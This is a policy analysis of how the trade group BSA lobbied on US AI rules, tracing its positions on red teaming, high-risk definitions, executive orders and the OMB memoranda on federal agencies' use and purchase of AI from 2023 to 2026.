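BSA supported watermarks that mark images and recordings as AI-made. It also supported the C2PA standard, which attaches to a file a record of its creator and edits and can help show that a photograph is genuine. BSA wanted the government to adopt such industry standards rather than write its own, and it repeated its 2019 call for work with international standards bodies.

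BSA recommended that red teams look for bias and harmful content as well as security flaws, and repeat their tests as the system changes. It advised them to work on an isolated copy, because an attack can corrupt the model. After testing, it said, companies should use several kinds of protection, such as a filter for harmful output combined with hidden instructions that steer the model.

But BSA thought red teaming was too expensive for all but high-risk systems. It also wanted policies to acknowledge that companies could do it internally, because testers may see confidential information. BSA had made a similar request in 2022, when it asked NIST to recognise in-house auditors. Confidentiality is a fair concern, though a contract can bind an outside tester to secrecy. For the largest models, the order at least required companies to send the results to the government. A company that tested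 its own hiring program would not have to share the results unless a regulator asked.

### A narrower idea of high risk

By this time, the definition of "high-risk" mattered much more. In April 2022, BSA had offered NIST three questions for identifying high-risk systems, about a system's importance to the organisation, its effects on people's legal position or opportunities, and its potential to injure people or threaten their rights. In 2023, Espinel instead called a system high-risk if it determined a person's eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to physical places open to the public.

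| System | Covered by the 2022 questions? | On the 2023 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that decides which applicants get a job | Yes | Yes |
| Program that decides who receives food assistance | Yes | No |
| Program that advises a parole board | Yes | No |
| Software that controls a chemical plant | Yes | No |
| Program that predicts faults in a phone network | Yes, if the network is vital to the company | No |

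The change is understandable, because BSA wrote the questions to help organisations set priorities under voluntary guidance, while the list would trigger legal duties. Companies need to know in advance whether a law applies to them. Espinel's proposed risk management programme would also cover a company's AI systems more generally, but only the listed uses would require annual assessments. The list leaves out most physical dangers and much of what governments do with AI, whereas Biden's order dealt with its use in parole and public benefits. It also leaves out the dangerous abilities of general-purpose models, which were the reason the order required reports.

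In February 2024, BSA described high-risk systems as those that make decisions that determine eligibility and "result in the provision or denial" of the opportunity. This wording could narrow the category further, because a seller might argue that a program that ranks applicants for a manager makes no decision, even if the manager reads only the top ten names.

### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025). The Republican platform had called the order "dangerous", according to Baker McKenzie's *United States*. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". DLA Piper's *White House AI executive order sets its sights on free market innovation* (2025) notes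 that the new order called for an immediate review of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The AI RMF survived because NIST had written it under the 2020 law, but the plan in Biden's order to build it into infrastructure rules lost its legal basis.

BSA praised Biden's order and later praised Trump's. In a 23 January statement (BSA, 2025), Aaron Cooper applauded Trump's order, above all for making better lives, the economy and security the main aims of AI policy. A trade association has to work with whoever is in office, so its praise for either order is weak evidence of what it would prefer.

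BSA's later statements are more informative. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) reports. The law firm points out that only Congress can override state laws, not the president alone. BSA (2025) welcomed the order's call for federal legislation the same day. In January 2026 BSA (2026) again urged Congress to pass a national AI law, with "Preempt With Precision" as a guiding principle. By then New York and California had passed laws on the most advanced models, and Colorado was considering changes to its AI act before it took effect.

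BSA still wants binding federal law, but its emphasis has changed. In 2023 Espinel asked Congress to impose duties on companies that had few. By 2026 states were imposing such duties, and BSA was asking Congress to replace some of their rules with a national one. A national law could require annual assessments and public certification, or it could remove state requirements and put little in their place, so BSA's support for one does not by itself show that it still wants the three duties Espinel proposed.

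## BSA and the rules for federal agencies' use of AI

Biden's order also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how federal agencies are managed, to write rules on how agencies use AI. OMB published a draft on 1 November 2023, two days after the order. The rules would bind agencies, not companies, but BSA's members still had a direct interest in the wording. Agencies buy much of the software they use, and an agency that has to test a system or account for its data will turn to the seller for help.

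### What OMB proposed

*Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a draft memorandum Young issued as OMB's director, would require every agency to name a chief AI officer within 60 days. This officer would promote the agency's use of AI and manage the risks. Most agencies would have to publish a yearly inventory of their uses of AI.

The strictest rules covered two classes of AI use. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as a basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on rights, opportunities or access to services. It was "safety-impacting" if it could meaningfully affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. OMB listed uses it presumed to fall into these classes, including uses in hiring, parole, dams and nuclear reactors. A chief AI officer could remove a particular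 system from its class after a written risk assessment.

For both classes, an agency would have to complete an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and have it reviewed by officials who had not helped develop it. It would then have to monitor the system and train its operators. For rights-impacting AI, the agency would also have to check whether some demographic groups got worse results, consult the people affected, tell them when AI had influenced a decision about them, and let them appeal to a human and, where practicable, opt out.

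An agency that had not put these minimum practices in place by 1 August 2024 would have to stop using the system. OMB could grant more time, and a chief AI officer could waive a practice that would increase risk overall or seriously impede critical work. The draft did not cover national security systems. The requirement to stop using noncompliant systems made these rules much stronger than the voluntary AI RMF.

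### BSA's requests and M-24-10

Goodloe gave BSA's view of the draft to the House subcommittee on 6 December, the day after OMB stopped taking comments. She welcomed its focus on risk and the new chief AI officers. More broadly, she worried that OMB's rules were one of at least six changes under way to the terms for selling technology to the government. The others included a revision of FedRAMP, the programme that approves the security of cloud services, and new cybersecurity rules for defence contractors. A single change can force a supplier to rework both its contracts and its product, so she asked OMB to coordinate them.

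OMB issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), on 28 March 2024. It kept the structure of the draft and changed many details. OMB explained its reasons the same day in *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), a reply to 208 submissions. OMB referred only to "commenters" in general and never named BSA, so the reply shows what OMB thought of an argument but not who persuaded it.

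| BSA's request | M-24-10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform definitions built on consequential decisions about individuals | One government-wide list of presumed uses and narrower wording on rights; safety still covers infrastructure and the environment | Partly adopted |
| Minimum practices anchored in the AI RMF | The AI RMF is an optional supplement, as in the draft | Not adopted |
| Impact assessments that fit the agency's role | Other ways to test a system when the agency cannot see its code, model or data | Partly adopted |
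| Protection for trade secrets and privacy | A supplier's description can replace the data itself, but must cover where the data came from | Partly adopted |
| More time | 1 December 2024 instead of 1 August | Adopted |
| Standard procurement requirements | Shared templates, with contract terms left to a later memorandum | Mostly deferred |

OMB dropped a plan to let agencies add their own lists of presumed uses. It also narrowed the definition of rights-impacting AI to systems whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision about a specific person or entity. If an agency bought the shop chain's ranking program, hiring would still be on the presumed list, but the chief AI officer could argue that a score considered alongside interviews and references was not a principal basis for the decision.

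Some commenters wanted OMB to replace the definitions with an exhaustive list of consequential decisions. OMB answered that the government's missions were too varied for any list to be complete. BSA wanted the definition of safety-impacting AI, too, to focus on decisions about individuals. That would have been a poor fit because a program that opens a dam's gates, for example, could flood a town without making a decision about any individual.

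BSA lost on the request that mattered most to its campaign. Goodloe argued that OMB's own list of practices created a "fragmented approach", and that the AI RMF would give agencies a common language. OMB only encouraged agencies to borrow from the AI RMF, alongside international standards and an earlier White House statement of principles. Its reply cited that passage but did not explain why OMB went no further. One likely reason is that the AI RMF is hard to combine with a duty to stop using AI that doesn't comply. An official can check whether an agency has completed an impact assessment, but it is much harder to tell when an agency has failed to "use" a framework of 72 optional subcategories. OMB could still have matched each practice to the nearest part of the AI RMF, which would have met much of BSA's complaint with little extra work.

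BSA got more of what it wanted on impact assessments, which NIST had declined to give their own category. OMB required agencies to conduct them and specified their contents. It also advised agencies to choose a target variable that properly represents the result they want, a subject BSA had raised with NIST in 2022. Both the requirement and the advice were already in OMB's draft, so they did not result from BSA's comments on it.

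Goodloe also wanted the assessments to take into account what a buyer can know. The draft already let an agency rely on "sufficient descriptive information" from the supplier if it could not get the data. In M-24-10, Young added that an agency without access to the model could query it and study the answers, or give the supplier test data and collect the results. Some commenters wanted agencies to report only on data they had contributed. OMB refused because flawed training data affects how a system performs later. That seems right, since an agency that examined only its own data could miss a bias that came with the model.

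Goodloe had objected to a passage in the draft that encouraged agencies to put "tailored risk management requirements" in contracts for generative AI. OMB deleted the word "tailored" but supplied no standard terms. Two other changes suited software companies. The draft had encouraged agencies to require red teaming by outsiders, but M-24-10 accepted the results of internal or external tests. Goodloe had also asked for agencies' AI strategies to encourage access to multiple clouds, and OMB added AI that works across several cloud services as an example of good purchasing.

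The evidence that BSA influenced M-24-10 is much weaker than the evidence that it influenced the AI RMF. For example, "many commenters" had complained about the August deadline, so BSA's influence cannot be separated from theirs.

### The case for stricter rules

Other commenters thought the draft was too weak. Some wanted OMB to ban certain uses, such as predictive policing and emotion recognition. Others asked it to make agencies publish source code and training data, or to tie agencies' budgets to compliance. OMB rejected all of these requests. Some commenters also feared that chief AI officers had too much freedom to grant waivers. OMB partly addressed this concern by requiring each officer to certify every year that existing waivers were still valid, and to publish a summary with the reasons.

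There is a good argument for holding agencies to stricter rules than companies, because a rejected job applicant can apply to another company, while someone denied asylum or veterans' benefits can't apply to another government. The critics were also right to worry about waivers, since the official who grants them is responsible for promoting AI too.

These demands conflict with BSA's over disclosure, scope and timing. The sharpest conflict is over disclosure, because a supplier whose source code and training data become public loses its trade secrets, and some suppliers would probably stop selling to the government. On scope, BSA's definition might have left out a forecast that sends more police to a neighbourhood, since that is not obviously a decision about an individual, whereas OMB kept crime forecasting on its presumed list. On timing, giving agencies longer to comply also left people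 longer without a guarantee of notice or appeal. BSA's testimony did not deal with waivers or bans.

### A bill to make agencies follow the AI RMF

Bills in Congress offered BSA another way to make the AI RMF the basis of federal policy. On 2 November 2023, the day after OMB released its draft, Senators Jerry Moran, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act (S. 3205). Representative Ted Lieu introduced a House version, H.R. 6936, in January 2024. The bills would have required agencies to follow the AI RMF when they used AI, just as President Trump had required them to follow the Cybersecurity Framework in 2017, and would have incorporated it into purchasing rules.

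Goodloe told the subcommittee that BSA supported efforts in Congress to base procurement rules on the AI RMF, though she did not name a bill. A law would be more durable, and she expected it to lead agencies and their contractors to organise their risk management in the same way. She also expected federal buying power to help make the government a "market leader on responsible AI". BSA's members would benefit too, because a company that already follows the AI RMF would have less to change for each new federal customer.

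Neither bill passed, and both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Lieu's 2026 bill revives the idea.

Later events support Goodloe's point about durability. OMB replaced M-24-10 after a year, when its minimum practices had been mandatory for only four months. But such a law would guarantee less than it seems to, because an agency could satisfy it by applying only a few subcategories unless OMB added firm requirements. It would also require agencies to use the AI RMF without fixing the framework's contents, which NIST is now revising on White House instructions.

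### M-24-18 and BSA's letter of March 2025

In September 2024, OMB issued M-24-18, a 36-page memorandum on AI contracts. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Guidance to Advance Federal AI Acquisition* (2024), the memorandum aimed to manage risk and performance, promote competition among suppliers and get agencies to work together. It applied to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 23 March 2025, and to renewals after that date.

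By then Trump had ordered a review of both memoranda, and on 12 March BSA wrote to OMB's new director, Russell Vought. The letter urged OMB to promote American leadership by "streamlining" how the government buys and uses AI (Weber, 2025, *BSA Outlines Proposals for OMB on Federal AI Placement*). BSA's requests on M-24-10 largely repeated Goodloe's. Its requests on M-24-18 were more detailed, and most would have lightened suppliers' duties.

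Six days earlier, a coalition of civil society groups led by the ACLU (2025) had asked OMB to do the opposite and keep the safeguards in both memoranda. It pointed out that some of these safeguards, including the yearly inventories and the guidance on finding and reducing discriminatory effects, were based on laws passed by Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) also called for agencies to keep reporting their inventories in the same detail.

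### The replacement memoranda

OMB replaced both memoranda on 3 April 2025, eleven days after M-24-18 began to apply to new contracts. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, set the new rules on using AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-22, set those on buying it. The table compares the new rules with the main requests in BSA's summary of its letter.

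| BSA's request | April 2025 text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One consensus-based framework for managing risk | OMB's own list of practices, with no mention of the AI RMF | Not adopted |
| Practices only for the high-risk uses that matter most | One "high-impact" class in place of two, with fewer presumed uses | Largely adopted |
| Simpler impact assessments | A summary of the data is enough, but agencies must add a cost analysis and a signature accepting the risk | Partly adopted |
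| Consistency, and reuse of systems that another agency has approved | Shared templates and a store of contract language, but no automatic acceptance of another agency's approval | Partly adopted |
| No duty to disclose sensitive proprietary information | Suppliers still provide information for impact assessments, and contracts must describe their testing | Not adopted |
| Narrower incident reporting, with more time | No duty to report incidents | Went further than BSA asked |
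| No need to meet performance standards before releasing a new version | OMB encourages agencies to require this but does not oblige them to | Partly adopted |
| Notice and a chance to fix faults before an agency stops using a system | No such process | Not adopted |

BSA's reasoning on new versions is weak. It said the requirement "prevents the release of new versions that can improve performance", but a performance standard blocks only the versions that fail it. Its objection would be stronger where testing delays an urgent security fix. OMB's compromise leaves the choice to each agency, which works against the consistency BSA also wanted.

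The lack of a requirement to report incidents is a bigger loss for agencies. BSA had asked OMB to define incidents more narrowly and allow more time for reporting, but had not asked it to drop reporting. An agency can still require reporting in a contract, but if it forgets to, it may be slow to learn that a system it uses has failed elsewhere.

M-25-21 kept several of the Biden rules despite the change of president. Agencies must still assess, test and monitor high-impact AI, and stop using it if they cannot comply. They must also keep their chief AI officers. At least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. The memo also kept the inventories, though OMB left their level of detail to later instructions.

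M-25-21 reduced M-24-10's fifteen minimum practices to seven, mostly by cutting protections for people affected by agencies' decisions. Vought kept human review and appeals but dropped the duties to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them and to let them opt out. He also dropped the separate check for worse results among some demographic groups, although agencies must still look for unlawful discrimination, and removed education, emotion detection and child welfare from the presumed list. BSA's summary does not include any of these cuts as a specific request, though its call for a narrower scope was consistent with them.

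BSA's members may dislike other parts of M-25-22. Vought told agencies to favour AI made in the United States, and BSA's members include the German company SAP and the Canadian company Shopify. He also told agencies to avoid depending on a single supplier, and suggested favouring companies that do not tie products together or offer exclusive discounts. Agencies must bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent.

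The changes BSA got are hard to attribute to its efforts. OMB issued the memoranda 22 days after BSA's letter, as part of a review the president had already ordered, and lighter rules were already the new administration's policy. OMB also removed even M-24-10's encouragement to use the AI RMF.

The new purchasing rules applied to tenders from 30 September 2025, so for about six months new tenders fell under neither memorandum's contract terms. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the seven practices in place. In July 2025 Trump also ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and in December OMB told agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to write this requirement into contracts. In May 2026 the policy database of the OECD (2026) still listed M-25-22 as guidance to agencies on buying AI.
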